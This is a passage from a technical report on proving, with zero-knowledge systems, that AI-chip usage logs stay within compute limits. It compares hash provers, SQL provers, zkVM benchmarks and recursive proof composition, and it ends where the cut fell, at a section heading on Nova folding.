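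The manufacturer could also add Poseidon2 to the chip's firmware, and at one record a minute the extra computation would be trivial. Rothblum, who helped design a fast prover for standard hashes, cautions that cryptographers have tested algebraic hashes much less than SHA-256 and that attackers have repeatedly found weaknesses in their structure. Rothblum also notes that an algebraic hash is efficient only over the field it was designed for. A chip that shipped with Poseidon2 would therefore tie its logs to one kind of prover for as long as it stayed in service.

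### Proving SHA-256 over bits

Recent provers largely remove the need for that trade-off. They use binary fields, where adding two bits is the same as XOR, so SHA-256's XORs add almost no work for the prover and each bit takes up only one bit of space.

*Flock* (Bünz, Rothblum and Wang, 2026) proved 42,000 SHA-256 compressions a second on one core of an Apple M4 Max. On several cores, it was more than nine times faster than Binius64, the previous leader, and more than 500 times faster than the best elliptic-curve system in the paper's tests. Part of the speed comes from proving large batches of identical circuits, as a usage log requires. Flock can also prove hash chains and Merkle paths, so it can link one hash to the next.

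*BinarySpartan* (Setty, 2026), first posted about six weeks after *Flock*, proved 401,000 SHA-256 hashes a second on a MacBook Pro with 12 M4 Max cores and no GPU. That rate includes the time to fill in the table. If each hash is one compression, a single laptop could prove the hashing for the reference workload about 48 times faster than the log grows. BinarySpartan needs no trusted setup, and its security depends on a hash function, so a quantum computer probably couldn't break it.

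With these provers, choosing SHA-256 over Poseidon2 no longer multiplies proving time by fifty or more. BinarySpartan would take about 12.5 microseconds per record, at five SHA-256 compressions each. Plonky3 would take 3.5 to 8.4 microseconds per record, at seven Poseidon2 runs each, depending on which of its measured rates applies. The comparison is rough because the machines differ, but it is hard to justify putting a less tested hash on every chip for a saving of that size.

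Flock is a research prototype, and Rothblum recommends against using it in production. He puts its overhead for SHA-256 at about 170 times the computation needed for the hashes themselves, measured without the processor's special SHA-256 instructions. An operator would also need a prover that hides the log, which not all fast provers do.

*Benchmarks Report* covers 15 systems. Seven do not provide zero knowledge, and six run at 96 to 100 bits of security instead of the usual 128. Only ProveKit and Ligetron combine zero knowledge, 128-bit security and resistance to quantum computers. Binius was the fastest on SHA-256, proving the hash of a 2,048-byte message in 103 milliseconds with 160 megabytes of memory. Spartan2 took 523 milliseconds and 1.9 gigabytes, and Expander took 543 milliseconds and 7 gigabytes. Ligetron was about 50 times slower than Binius, and its proof was 7.2 megabytes.

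These times don't translate directly into rates for a log. A 2,048-byte message takes only 33 compressions, so the fixed work that any proof requires accounts for much of each measurement. A log prover spreads that work over millions of hashes. Setty reports 6.2 milliseconds for the same task, the shortest time in the suite.

Signature checks remain slow to prove. The M1 tests used ECDSA, a common elliptic-curve signature scheme. Miden, a zkVM (a virtual processor whose execution can be proved correct) with a special instruction for elliptic curves, proved one check in 346 milliseconds. The purpose-built circuits took longer, at 1.14 seconds for Barretenberg and 2.35 seconds for ProveKit. Proving a day's 100,000 checks one after another on one M1 computer would take nearly 10 hours with Miden and about 32 hours with Barretenberg. Batching should reduce this time, but an operator that can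 check signatures outside the proof has a good reason to do so.

Hash-based signatures would be much faster to prove. Checking one signature in a scheme that researchers have proposed for Ethereum takes about 160 hashes, according to Rothblum. Flock can prove 660,000 BLAKE3 compressions a second on ten cores, so proving the hashing for 100,000 such signatures would take about 24 seconds. Flock doesn't yet prove the whole signature check, and chips would have to support the new signatures. But manufacturers may have to replace elliptic-curve signatures anyway because of quantum computers.

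### Totals too large for the field

The sum needs few equations, but an unchecked overflow could make the proof worthless. Numbers in a finite field start again from zero when they reach p, which in Stwo is 2^31 − 1, or 2,147,483,647. If the toy log's total were 2,147,483,700, the field would hold 53, and a circuit that didn't check for overflow would accept the total as below 100.

Realistic totals are far larger. A total of 10^26 operations needs 87 bits, so the sum would wrap around about 47 quadrillion times in a 31-bit field.

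Choosing a larger unit doesn't solve the problem. In units of 10^15 operations, the total is 10^11, which still needs 37 bits. In units of 10^18, the total would fit, but an H100 does at most about 1.2 × 10^17 eight-bit operations in a minute, so every chip's record would round down to zero.

Circuit designers instead split the number into pieces called limbs, which work like the digits in written addition. Six limbs of 16 bits hold 96 bits, enough for the total. For each record, the circuit adds the matching limbs and any carry from the limb below:

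new limb = old limb + record's limb + carry in − 65,536 × carry out

Each carry must be 0 or 1, and a range check must show that each new limb is below 65,536. Without the range checks, a dishonest prover could skip a carry or let a limb wrap around, and so reach almost any total. Each record needs about ten lookups, six for the running total and four for the record's own work, which take very little computation compared with the hashing.

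Subtraction needs the same care. A record's work is the difference between two counter readings, so if the counter resets and the reading drops from 1,000 to 50, the difference is −950. A circuit that treated this as an ordinary field element would subtract 950 units from the site's total. A range check on every difference rejects such a record, so the operator has to account for the reset.

Elliptic-curve systems avoid some of this work because their fields are much larger. Gu and colleagues use a 254-bit field, in which an 87-bit total can't wrap around, although the circuit still needs range checks to catch negative numbers. In binary fields, one plus one is zero, so the circuit has to add integers with explicit carry logic, as a processor does. For an 87-bit total this takes about 86 ANDs per record, less than a thousandth of what the hashing takes.

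### Provers for database queries

A regulator's questions are database queries, such as asking for the total work done by all chips on a given day or the total for each job. Several teams have built provers for SQL, the standard language for these queries.

Suppose a query covers only records with at least 30 units of work. To filter the rows, Gu and colleagues give each one a private bit and require that (work − 30) + bit × u lie between 0 and u − 1, where u is an upper bound such as 256. For a record of 40 units, the bit must be 0, because a 1 would give 266. For a record of 25 units, the bit must be 1, because a 0 would give −5, while a 1 gives 251, which is in range. The circuit adds up only the rows whose bit is 0, and since the amount of work determines the bit, the prover cannot leave out a qualifying row.

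Totals for each job require sorting as well. The prover lists the records again in order of job and shows that the new list is a rearrangement of the old one. It adds the same random number to every entry in both lists, then multiplies the entries of each list together. If the two products match, the lists almost certainly contain the same entries. The running total then restarts whenever the job label changes. This gives the breakdown by job needed to apply the EU's single-model threshold, assuming the jobs are labelled honestly.

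*ZKSQL* (Li, Weng and colleagues, 2023) proves a query one step at a time. When a filter removes a row, the system keeps a blank row in its place so that the verifier can't tell how many records passed. This padding made some queries with many joins about ten times slower, but hardly affected a query that mostly adds up values. The prover and verifier exchange messages throughout, and the proof convinces only the verifier who took part, so an operator that answers to both a regulator and a treaty partner would have to run the whole process twice. In tests on tables of 60,000 to 240,000 rows, queries took minutes on cloud servers with 16 virtual processors. Li and colleagues thought the overhead was probably too high for very large datasets.

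PoneglyphDB produces a single proof that anyone can check. On a server with two Intel processors, proving a query with a filter, grouping and eight aggregates took 180 seconds for 60,000 rows and 683 seconds for 240,000. Memory use rose from 1.5 to 5.1 gigabytes. For the smaller table, the proof was 8.6 kilobytes and took 0.6 seconds to verify.

Later systems are much faster. *TruthTable* (Namboothiry, Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) ran 17 of the 22 queries in TPC-H, a standard database benchmark, over a million rows. Proving took 55 seconds on average and checking took 32 milliseconds. The system also plans each query to minimize proving time instead of running time, which made some proofs up to twice as fast.

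The company Space and Time has a prover that adds private columns for each step of a query, commits to them, and runs the sum-check protocol over the result. *Proof of SQL* reports times under a second for filters and grouped sums over more than a million rows on NVIDIA A100 GPUs. *ZK-Proven SQL Queries* gives a more conservative limit of three seconds for a table of a million rows. The company says security audits are still under way.

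| System | Rows tested | Proving time | Time for 144 million rows at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKSQL | 60,000 to 240,000 | minutes | not estimated |
| PoneglyphDB | 240,000 | 683 seconds | 4.7 days |
| TruthTable | 1 million | 55 seconds on average | 2.2 hours |
| Proof of SQL | more than 1 million | 1 to 3 seconds | 2 to 7 minutes |

The last column assumes that proving time grows in proportion to table size and that the machine has enough memory. The queries and machines also differ. Even so, proving a query over a day of the reference log looks feasible with the newer systems. IPTF's *space and time*, a profile of the product on an Ethereum website, reports that the product handles tables of up to hundreds of millions of rows, the right size for a day's log.

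An and colleagues doubt that database provers suit telemetry, because networks can produce millions of records a second and routers are too weak for heavy cryptography. The objection about speed is weaker for chip logs, which grow by only 1,667 records a second in the reference workload.

More seriously, these fast times leave out the SHA-256 hashing. PoneglyphDB and Proof of SQL commit to a table with their own algebraic commitments, so they don't prove a hash for each row. Someone then has to confirm that the committed table is the real one. PoneglyphDB proposes an auditor who reads the raw database. In Space and Time's design, new data passes through the verifier, which computes the commitment itself. Both arrangements show the log to an outsider, which the operator wanted to avoid.

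The operator could instead prove that the database commitment contains exactly the records that the chips hashed and signed, but this would require proving all 720 million compressions. BinarySpartan appears fast enough for that, but it works over a binary field, while the database provers with elliptic-curve commitments work over large prime fields. The operator would therefore also have to prove that both commitments hold the same data. If the chips signed the same kind of commitment that the database uses, the hashing would be unnecessary. A chip that already makes elliptic-curve signatures can probably compute such a commitment once a minute, but the manufacturer would have to build in that function.

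## Running the log check as a program in a zkVM

A purpose-built circuit lets a laptop prove the hashing for the reference workload, but somebody has to design the circuit and revise it whenever the regulator changes the rule. With a zkVM, the operator writes the check as an ordinary program and proves that a virtual processor ran it correctly. This makes development much easier, but each hash takes hundreds of times longer to prove unless the zkVM has special support for hashing.

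### From Rust code to a proof

For the toy log, the program could be this short in Rust, a common language for zkVM programs:

```rust
let records = read_private_input();
let mut total: u128 = 0;
for record in &records {
    total += record.work as u128;
}
assert!(total < 100);
publish(merkle_root(&records));
```

The program reads the records privately, adds up the work values, and publishes only the Merkle root. If the total is 100 or more, the program stops with an error before it publishes anything, so the operator can't produce the proof that the verifier expects.

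A compiler translates the program into instructions for RISC-V, an open design for processors. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026), which examined six zkVMs, found RISC-V in all of them. The zkVM runs the compiled program and records every step in a table called the execution trace, with one row per instruction. If the records start at memory address 1,000 and are 128 bytes long, a simplified version of the loop produces these rows for record 1:

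| Cycle | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | load the work value at the address in register 10 into register 6 | register 6 = 40 |
| 2 | add register 6 to register 5, the running total | register 5 = 40 |
| 3 | add 128 to register 10 | register 10 = 1,128 |
| 4 | unless register 10 is 1,384, return to the load instruction | returns |

The three records take 12 cycles, and therefore 12 rows, whereas the purpose-built circuit needed three rows. The zkVM's rows are also wider, because each one must be able to represent any instruction.

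The proof must show that each row holds the instruction the program calls for at that point. The prover does this with a lookup into a table of the compiled program, using the position set by the previous row.

It must also establish that the instruction gave the right result. RISC-V registers in these systems often hold 32 bits, so the rule for addition is

result = first input + second input − 2^32 × carry

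where the carry is 0 or 1 and a range check keeps the result below 2^32. The zkVM's designers write such a rule once for every instruction, and every program then uses the same rules.

Memory is harder, because a program may read a value that it wrote millions of cycles earlier. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, explains that a circuit can't contain random-access memory as such, so the prover needs a separate argument that the reads and writes are consistent. In one common method, the prover lists every access with its address, time and value, then sorts a second copy of the list by address and time. To show that the two lists match, it combines the entries in each list with a random number, multiplies them together and compares the products, as a database prover does when it sorts records by job. In the sorted list, each read must have the same value as the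 entry before it for that address. If the operator claimed that cycle 1 loaded 4 instead of 40, the list would have a write of 40 at address 1,000 followed by a read of 4, and the check would fail.

Even a simple addition involves this memory check. Alt's *Faster zkVM proofs via WebAssembly and crush* reports that zkVMs such as SP1 and OpenVM treat registers as another part of memory. An addition therefore takes two memory reads and a write as well as the sum.

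Once the table is complete, the prover commits to it and proves that it follows the rules, using a STARK, a sum-check protocol or a similar system. The verifier checks the proof against the public output and a hash that identifies the compiled program, without running the program.

The records stay hidden only if the zkVM's proofs are zero-knowledge. RareSkills, which teaches blockchain programming, notes that zkVMs rarely keep the computation private, despite the name. Exceptions include RISC Zero, which An and colleagues used and describe as hiding a program's inputs, and the system in *ZEE200* (Jo, Kolesnikov and Yang, 2026), which runs ordinary C programs in zero knowledge at 200,000 cycles a second.

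### What an ordinary program saves

The operator doesn't have to design limbs, carries and range checks for large totals. The Rust program declares its total as a `u128`, a 128-bit integer, and the compiler produces the instructions that handle the carries. The programmer can still choose an integer type that is too small. A 64-bit total of operations would overflow after about 150 one-minute records from H100s at peak speed, and in Rust's optimized builds the total would then restart from zero unless the programmer had turned on overflow checks.

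Changing the rule means editing the program. To exclude jobs below a certain size, for example, the operator adds one line inside the loop. If the limit is a public input, the regulator can change it without new code.

Teams can also prove the execution of existing software. *Embedded Blockchain Infrastructure Management (eBIM)* (2026) describes Zeth, a program that RISC Zero's developers released in 2023 to prove Ethereum blocks. Zeth runs Ethereum transactions using existing Rust code compiled to RISC-V.

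A more demanding case is the Bitcoin block prover described in *Running Core's real consensus code inside a zkVM* (2026), by the pseudonymous developer Defenwcyke. Bitcoin has no separate written specification, and its main software, Bitcoin Core, effectively defines the rules. Defenwcyke first tried hand-built circuits, then a program in Cairo, a language for writing provable programs, but was never sure that either matched Bitcoin Core in every unusual case. Compiling Bitcoin Core's own C++ code for RISC Zero largely removed that doubt. This required two small changes to the code and some supporting software to run it without an operating system.

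A regulator could get the same benefit by publishing the log-checking program. The operator and its auditors could run it on test logs outside the zkVM, where it would take seconds, and argue about what the rule means before anyone generates a proof.

Existing code doesn't always work unchanged, though. Bitcoin Core keeps its records of unspent coins in a database, which the zkVM couldn't accommodate, so Defenwcyke replaced it with a set of hash trees. Some C++ start-up code also failed to run automatically, so one kind of signature check used the wrong data, without any error, until Defenwcyke called that code explicitly. In *Integrating block operations with RISC Zero (and some early benchmarks)*, unnawut (2025) found that RISC Zero could neither create very large lists nor compute their Merkle roots without workarounds, while SP1, a competing zkVM, could handle them.

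The verifier also has to know which program the proof is about. A hash identifies the program, but to connect that hash to readable source code, a regulator must compile the source and get the same hash. Defenwcyke's compiled file contained the names of the folders in which the compiler ran, so building it in another folder gave a different hash. Defenwcyke therefore supplies a fixed build environment, but as of August 2026 nobody outside the project had repeated the build.

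Any edit to the program also changes the hash. Each of Defenwcyke's proofs builds on the previous one, starting from the first Bitcoin block, and all of them must come from the same program, so fixes to the program forced the project to start again four times in three days. A regulator that receives a separate proof for each day's log could avoid this by accepting proofs from the old program for days before a change and requiring the new program after it.

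Even if the source code matches, the compiler could translate it wrongly, a danger that *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) examines. Bugs in the zkVM itself could also let an operator prove a false result, so the convenience of using a zkVM depends on the security of a large piece of shared software.

### Hashes, signatures and precompiles

The overhead of this generality is clearest for SHA-256. A basic RISC-V processor has no instruction to rotate the bits of a word, so each rotation takes two shifts and an OR. Applying this to the operations in NIST's standard gives 36 instructions for each of the 64 rounds and 21 for each of the 48 extra words that the function derives from its input. With eight final additions, one compression takes about 3,300 instructions, not counting loads and stores.

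Loads and stores can add substantially to the proving work. RISC-V has 32 registers, while SHA-256 keeps eight working values and sixteen words of input in use, along with temporary results and addresses. When a compiler runs out of registers, it adds instructions that move values to memory and back. Alt points out that these moves take little time on a real chip, but that memory access takes more work in a zkVM.

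Alt's team tried to avoid the problem by compiling programs to WebAssembly, a different instruction format, and then to a virtual processor that needs to move values around less. For 25,000 iterations of Keccak, this reduced the number of cells in the trace by a factor of 1.62 and made proving 1.58 times faster. Neither this version nor the one it was compared with used special support for hashing. An improvement of this size helps any program, but it is small compared with the gap between a zkVM and a purpose-built circuit.

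A precompile, which is a purpose-built circuit inside the zkVM, closes much more of the gap. To hash a block, the program puts the data in memory and calls the precompile with a special instruction. The prover then fills in a separate SHA-256 table instead of thousands of rows in the general-purpose table, and the memory argument ensures that both tables use the same data.

A precompile that does one round per row would need 64 rows for each compression. Reading the 16 words of data and the eight words of the current hash value, then writing eight words back, would take up to 32 more rows at one word per row. That makes up to 96 rows, about 35 times fewer than the 3,300 instructions. The saving in proving time is harder to predict because the rows differ in width.

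Defenwcyke reports a measured count of about 2.1 million cycles for checking one Bitcoin input, which usually means checking a signature. The test ran Bitcoin Core's own signature library in ordinary instructions but used RISC Zero's SHA-256 precompile for the hashing.

Defenwcyke also tried two ways to speed up the signature checks. Moving the library's large-number arithmetic to another RISC Zero precompile made it about 10% slower. Replacing the whole library with k256, which is written in Rust, made one common type of signature check about six times faster and the proof for a real input 4.7 to 5.3 times faster. RISC Zero maintains a version of k256 that uses its large-number precompile, which probably explains most of the gain. A precompile apparently helps much less when the surrounding code was written for a different processor.

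| Operation | Ordinary instructions | With a precompile |
|---|---|---|
| One SHA-256 compression | at least 3,300 cycles | about 100 rows (estimate) |
| One Bitcoin input, mostly a signature check | 2.1 million cycles | about 400,000 to 450,000 cycles |

The last figure assumes that cycles fell in proportion to proving time. Defenwcyke later removed k256 because the project aimed to prove Bitcoin Core's own code. A chip operator wouldn't have that reason to keep a slower library, but it would have to persuade the regulator that the replacement accepts exactly the same signatures.

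By these counts, proving a signature check in ordinary instructions takes about as long as proving 630 SHA-256 compressions. Checking one signature per record would therefore take over a hundred times as much proving as the record's five compressions. If each chip instead signed once a day, the 100,000 checks would take 210 billion cycles, compared with about 2.4 trillion for the day's hashing.

### How fast one machine can go

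Developers usually measure a zkVM's speed in cycles proved per second. *Faster Real-Time Proving with OpenVM 2.0 Beta* (Sun, 2026) reports 19.4 million cycles per second on one NVIDIA RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card. That is roughly twice the speed of the version released three months earlier. The proofs are under 300 kilobytes, and the system provides 100 bits of provable security, including against quantum computers.

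Jolt, a zkVM from the research group of the venture capital firm a16z crypto, is the fastest on a laptop among the systems here. a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* introduced Lattice Jolt, a version that proves over 2 million cycles a second on a MacBook's processor and over 10 million when it also uses the GPU. The earlier version, which used elliptic curves, proved about 1 million a second on the processor and about 4 million with the GPU.

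Lattice Jolt's security depends on a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that researchers believe even quantum computers can't solve. The new commitment scheme, Akita, uses 128-bit numbers instead of 256-bit ones. Most of the prover's work is multiplication, which is several times faster on numbers half as long.

Lattice Jolt doesn't yet hide the program's inputs, so an operator can't use it by itself to keep a log private. The developers plan to add zero knowledge, as The Quantum Insider's *a16z Crypto Rebuilds Jolt Proof System With Post-Quantum Security And Faster Performance* also notes. Until they do, its speed only shows how quickly a laptop can prove that a log check is correct without keeping the log private.

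The table applies these rates to a day of the reference workload to give a rough estimate of the job's size. It assumes five SHA-256 compressions per record, 3,300 cycles per compression and no precompile.

| zkVM and machine | Cycles a second | Compressions a second | Time to prove one day's hashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVM 2.0 Beta, one RTX 5090 | 19.4 million | about 5,800 | 34 hours |
| Lattice Jolt, MacBook with GPU | over 10 million | about 3,000 | under 3 days |
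| Lattice Jolt, MacBook processor only | over 2 million | about 600 | under 14 days |

These estimates leave out loads, stores, parsing and the sum. Even so, two RTX 5090s might keep up with the log, which a zkVM on ordinary hardware could hardly have done a few years ago. Purpose-built circuits are still much faster, with BinarySpartan's SHA-256 rate on a MacBook's processor over 600 times the estimate for Lattice Jolt without the GPU.

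a16z crypto estimates that proving a program with Lattice Jolt takes roughly 10,000 times the computation needed to run it. *Jolt gets a 6× speedup* gives an overhead of just under 100,000 times for an earlier version and around a million times for competing systems. By comparison, Rothblum puts the overhead of Flock on SHA-256 at about 170 times. a16z crypto doesn't expect a zkVM to match provers tuned for a single task, and compares that goal to asking a general-purpose processor to match a custom chip at every job.

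Provers for hashing and provers for ordinary programs favor different number systems, which is part of the problem. The fastest SHA-256 provers use binary fields, but a16z crypto points out that proving ordinary multiplication in these fields takes a lot of computation. It therefore expected a hash-based version of Jolt to use more memory and produce larger proofs. Chowdhary (2026), in *LayerZero Adds Hash-Based Proving to Jolt Pro*, reports that LayerZero, which led the work on Akita, announced its own hash-based version on November 29, 2026. A log check is mostly hashing with very little multiplication, so it is unusually well suited to binary fields and poorly suited to a prover built around general arithmetic.

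Microsoft Research's *Proof-based general-purpose computing with Magnetar* (2026), by Srinath Setty, who also designed BinarySpartan, introduces a system that proves programs written in standard programming languages and resists quantum computers. Microsoft promises "major speed gains" in its summary but gives no rate. Setty's work on SHA-256 makes Magnetar worth testing on logs, but a hash prover's speed doesn't establish how fast a zkVM will be.

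Lattice Jolt also needs about 200 bytes of memory for every cycle it proves, down from about 300 in the elliptic-curve version. Hashing one minute of records from 100,000 chips in ordinary instructions takes about 1.7 billion cycles, so proving it takes about 330 gigabytes. A machine with 64 gigabytes could handle fewer than 20,000 records at once. Operators can split a long run into pieces and join the proofs afterwards, which adds some work.

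### Why a CoreMark rate may not apply to hashing

Sun measured OpenVM at 19.4 million cycles a second on CoreMark, a standard test for small processors that searches and sorts lists, multiplies small matrices, and steps through text one character at a time. A log check instead spends nearly all its time on the shifts, XORs, ANDs and additions in SHA-256.

A cycle takes a fixed amount of time on a real processor, but the time needed to prove one depends on the instruction. To prove an XOR of two words, the zkVM must break them into bits or small pieces, while an addition needs only a carry and a range check. Many zkVMs also have separate tables for different types of instruction, so the total proving time depends on how full each table gets. A program that relies heavily on one type of instruction can therefore be faster or slower to prove per cycle than the CoreMark benchmark.

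Precompiles make cycles per second an even less useful measure. A call to a SHA-256 precompile may count as only a few cycles but add dozens of wide rows to another table. A zkVM running a program that mostly calls the precompile could therefore prove far fewer cycles per second than it does on CoreMark, yet hash much faster than it would with ordinary instructions. Axiom, which develops OpenVM, supplies such extensions. To compare zkVMs for a log check, an operator should measure hashes or records proved per second, not cycles.

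Differences in instruction size and security level also complicate the comparison. Sun's test used 32-bit RISC-V instructions, while a16z crypto's rates are for 64-bit ones. A 64-bit instruction can do twice as much work when adding up large totals, but it gives little advantage for SHA-256, which works on 32-bit words. OpenVM has 100 bits of security, while Lattice Jolt is designed for 128.

### The router-log test

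An and colleagues ran what is still the closest published test to a chip log, using RISC Zero to prove totals over network traffic records. The proof took 87 minutes for 3,000 records, which is discouraging, but that time reflects the specific program and machine used.

An and colleagues ran a Rust program in the zkVM that combined the simulated routers' records into one table of traffic flows. For each batch, the program

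- verified the proof for the previous batch, so that the table had an unbroken history;
- hashed each router's records and compared the results with the published hashes;
- looked up the matching flow for each record, checked its old entry against the Merkle tree, and added the new values;
- updated the tree and produced the new version.

A second program ran queries on the combined table. In An and colleagues' example, it checked the relevant entries against the tree, then added up the number of network hops for all traffic between two addresses. This is very close to adding up the work done by a selected group of chips.

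The workstation had 64 gigabytes of memory and ran version 3.0 of RISC Zero without a GPU. When An and colleagues altered a record after the router had published its hash, the program found the mismatch and produced no proof.

Their estimate of 35,000 hashes over the 87 minutes is 6.7 hashes a second. The reference workload needs about 3,300 hashes a second with fresh trees, which would take roughly 500 such workstations.

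Updating the Merkle tree took most of the proving time, partly because An and colleagues modified an existing tree, which took about six times as many hashes as building a new one would have. Their profile doesn't separate hashing from moving the tree's data, and they don't say whether their program used RISC Zero's SHA-256 precompile.

How to speed up the proof depends on whether the program used the precompile. If it hashed in ordinary instructions, at two compressions per hash, the 35,000 hashes took at least 230 million cycles and the workstation proved about 45,000 cycles a second. Lattice Jolt is now about 45 times faster than that on a laptop processor, although it does not yet hide its inputs. In this case, the program needs a precompile. If the program did use the precompile, the hashing would have needed only about 7 million rows, and most of the 87 minutes must have gone into something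 else, such as handling the tree's data or verifying the previous proof. The program itself would then need improving.

An and colleagues call their system a proof of concept and suggest several improvements they had not tested. They expect a GPU to be about ten times faster. With fresh trees, that would reduce the 500 workstations to about 50. They also suggest dividing the records by router or flow, proving the parts in parallel and merging the results.

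Their test is therefore good evidence that a zkVM can enforce this kind of log check, but weak evidence of how fast a well-designed version of the check would run. It covers only 3,000 records, about two seconds of the reference workload, so it can't show how memory use, failures or the backlog would change over days of continuous proving.

The program's public output would need to change however fast the proving was. It grew by about 59 bytes per record, and at that rate a day of the reference workload would produce 8.5 gigabytes, nearly half the size of the log. A chip-log program should publish only the root, the number of records and the answer, to save space and to avoid revealing more than the operator intended.

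### Bitcoin Core as a test of signature checks

Defenwcyke's Bitcoin prover gives better evidence about signatures, because it ran on GPUs and processed real transactions. RISC Zero took about 2.7 seconds to prove an input of 2.1 million cycles on an NVIDIA L40S, a data-center GPU, or roughly 780,000 cycles a second. This is about one twenty-fifth of OpenVM's rate on CoreMark, though the GPUs, zkVMs and programs all differ.

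For block 962,000, Defenwcyke split 8,006 inputs into 16 groups and proved them on a single L40S GPU. Proving took 8.44 hours and joining the 16 proofs took another 1.28, for a total of 9.72 hours. The total does not include the proof that the coins were unspent.

The time per input varied from 0.58 seconds in the fastest group to 15.29 in the slowest, because some Bitcoin inputs need several signature checks and others contain long scripts. Chip signatures would be far more uniform. Eight consecutive groups took almost exactly 2.4 seconds per input. That figure and the earlier 2.7 are probably the best guide to a log with one signature of the same kind per entry.

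Checking 100,000 daily signatures at 2.4 to 2.7 seconds each would take 67 to 75 hours on one L40S, so an operator would need about three cards to keep up. Signing every hour would require about 70 cards, and signing every record would require more than 4,000. If k256 gave the same improvement as in Defenwcyke's test, one card could check the daily signatures in 13 to 16 hours. Miden does one check every 346 milliseconds on an M1 computer, which suggests that a zkVM designed with elliptic curves in mind could be faster still.

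The same test shows that an estimate for a continuous workload can be far off. Before timing block 962,000, Defenwcyke estimated that about six L40S cards could keep up with new Bitcoin blocks. At 9.72 GPU-hours per block, with a new block about every ten minutes, it would take 58 cards. Defenwcyke had expected recent blocks to contain 6,000 to 10,000 inputs, so this one was not unusually large. Even blocks with 6,000 inputs, at 2.7 seconds per input, would require 27 cards.

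## Proving a log that never ends: recursion and folding

A single proof over a day of the reference log would need too much memory. One SHA-256 compression takes about 22,700 AND operations, so the day's 720 million compressions need about 1.6 × 10^13 of them. Storing one bit for each operation would take two terabytes before the prover had encoded anything. New records would also keep arriving while the prover worked.

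The operator can divide the log into batches instead. Five minutes of records from 100,000 chips make a batch of 500,000 records, which take 2.5 million compressions. The bits for one batch take up about 7 gigabytes, so a workstation can hold them. A day has 288 batches, and the operator still has to show that the batches follow one another and that their totals add up.

### Linking one batch to the next

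The simplest way to link batches is to commit to the state of the log after each one. The state holds the running total, the number of records so far, and each chip's latest reading and hash-chain value. For every batch, the operator proves that it knows the old state, that it added the new records correctly, and that the new commitment holds the result. The verifier never sees the total, but at the end of the period the operator gives one more small proof that the committed total is below the limit.

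With this method the verifier checks 288 proofs a day. At 300 kilobytes each, roughly the size of an OpenVM proof, they total 86 megabytes a day. A regulator could easily handle that, but a treaty partner that joined after a year would have to download and check 105,120 proofs, or about 32 gigabytes.

Incrementally verifiable computation (IVC) replaces all these proofs with one. Kothapalli, Setty and Tzialla, in *Nova*, define it for a function F that a prover applies again and again:

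new state = F(old state, private input)

For a usage log, the private input is the latest batch, and F would

- hash the records and compare the result with the root that the operator published for that batch;
- check that each chip's records continue from its last one in the old state;
- add the new work to the total;
- output the new state.

At each step, the prover shows that it applied F correctly to the newest batch and that it checked a valid proof for the step before. Proving that another proof is valid is called recursion. If the newest proof is valid, the one before it was too, and so on back to the empty log. The proof's size and checking time don't depend on the number of steps, so the verifier can delete the earlier proofs. It must still keep the published batch roots, or a hash chain over them, because otherwise the operator could start again with an invented log.

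Recursion adds work for the prover, which has to express the verifier's check as a circuit. A check that takes milliseconds on a processor can need millions of equations, especially if it involves hashing many Merkle paths.

### A chain or a tree

In a chain, the proof for each batch checks the proof for the previous one. Suppose each batch covers five minutes of the log. If a batch takes four minutes to prove, the operator has an up-to-date proof four minutes after the batch closes. If it takes 20 minutes, a day's log takes four days to prove. Adding machines helps only if they can share the work on a single batch.

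In a tree, the operator proves the batches separately and then joins neighboring proofs in pairs. Each join proves that both halves are valid and that the second starts from the state where the first ended. The operator can find all the starting states in advance by running F without proving it, which is far quicker. At 20 minutes a batch, four machines can therefore keep up by taking turns.

The operator can join batch proofs throughout the day. By the time the last batch proof is ready, the operator has already joined the first 256 into one. Five more joins complete the groups of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 batches that include the last batch, and a sixth connects the final 32 batches to the first 256 to produce the day's proof.

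Joining proofs can be slow. In Defenwcyke's Bitcoin test, joining 16 proofs took 1.28 hours on one GPU, or nearly five minutes per proof. At that rate, the six final joins would take about half an hour, and joining all 288 batches would occupy one GPU for 23 hours a day. A newer zkVM would probably be faster, but an operator should measure joins separately from the rest of the proving work.

| With 288 batches a day | Chain | Tree |
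|---|---|---|
| Batches in progress at once | 1 | as many as there are machines |
| Work left after the last batch closes | 1 step | 1 batch proof and 6 joins |
| Proof checks inside other proofs | 288 | 574 |
| Work to redo if batch 10 was wrong | 279 steps | 1 batch proof and 9 joins |
| Depth after a year | 105,120 steps | 17 levels |

Memory use is similar, because each machine holds one batch at a time. A tree also has to store finished proofs until their neighbors are ready, but the proofs are small.

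Both chains and trees can recover from a crash. A chain restarts from its last finished proof and loses at most one step of work, but it then has to catch up on the log that accumulated during the outage. If each step takes four minutes and covers five minutes of log, the backlog shrinks by one minute per step, so the prover needs four hours to catch up after an hour's outage. In a tree, another machine can take over the failed batch while the rest continue.

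The last row of the table matters for security because the standard security argument becomes much weaker with every level of recursion. Kothapalli and colleagues therefore treat the number of steps as fixed in their security definition. They know of no attack on deep recursion, but a chain that grows by 288 steps a day goes far beyond what the argument covers. A tree of 17 levels stays much closer to that limit. An operator could also build a tree for each day and chain the daily proofs, which would add only 365 steps a year.

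### Late and missing records

Suppose a network fault delays chip A's 09:02 record until 09:20. By then, the operator has already published the root for the batch covering 09:02. If the verifier let the operator change that root, the operator could rewrite the log, so the late record has to go into a later batch with its original time.

If each chip keeps a hash chain, F can accept chip A's records only in order. The operator would hold back the records from 09:03 onward until the missing one arrived, then add them all at once. No record could count twice, because each one fits in only one place in the chain. A simpler remedy is to close each batch ten minutes late. This delays the proof by ten minutes, but few records then need special treatment.

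Some records will never arrive. The chip's next counter reading still covers the missing minute unless the counter reset in between. If it did reset, or if the chip restarted its hash chain after a crash, F needs a rule for the gap. F could count each missing minute as if the chip had run at full speed, which makes the total an upper limit that an operator can't reduce by losing records.

This wouldn't raise the total much at a well-run site. If 0.1% of the day's records were missing and the chips ran at 40% of peak, the rule would add about 0.25%. But an operator with many broken chips would want to declare them out of service, and the verifier would need a way to check that they were.

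Keeping every chip's latest reading in the state adds to the hashing. For each batch, the prover must hash a tree of 100,000 old readings and a tree of 100,000 new ones. At two compressions per reading and two per join, this adds about 800,000 compressions, or nearly a third of what the records need. Longer batches would reduce this proportion because the trees stay the same size.

### How Nova folds two statements into one

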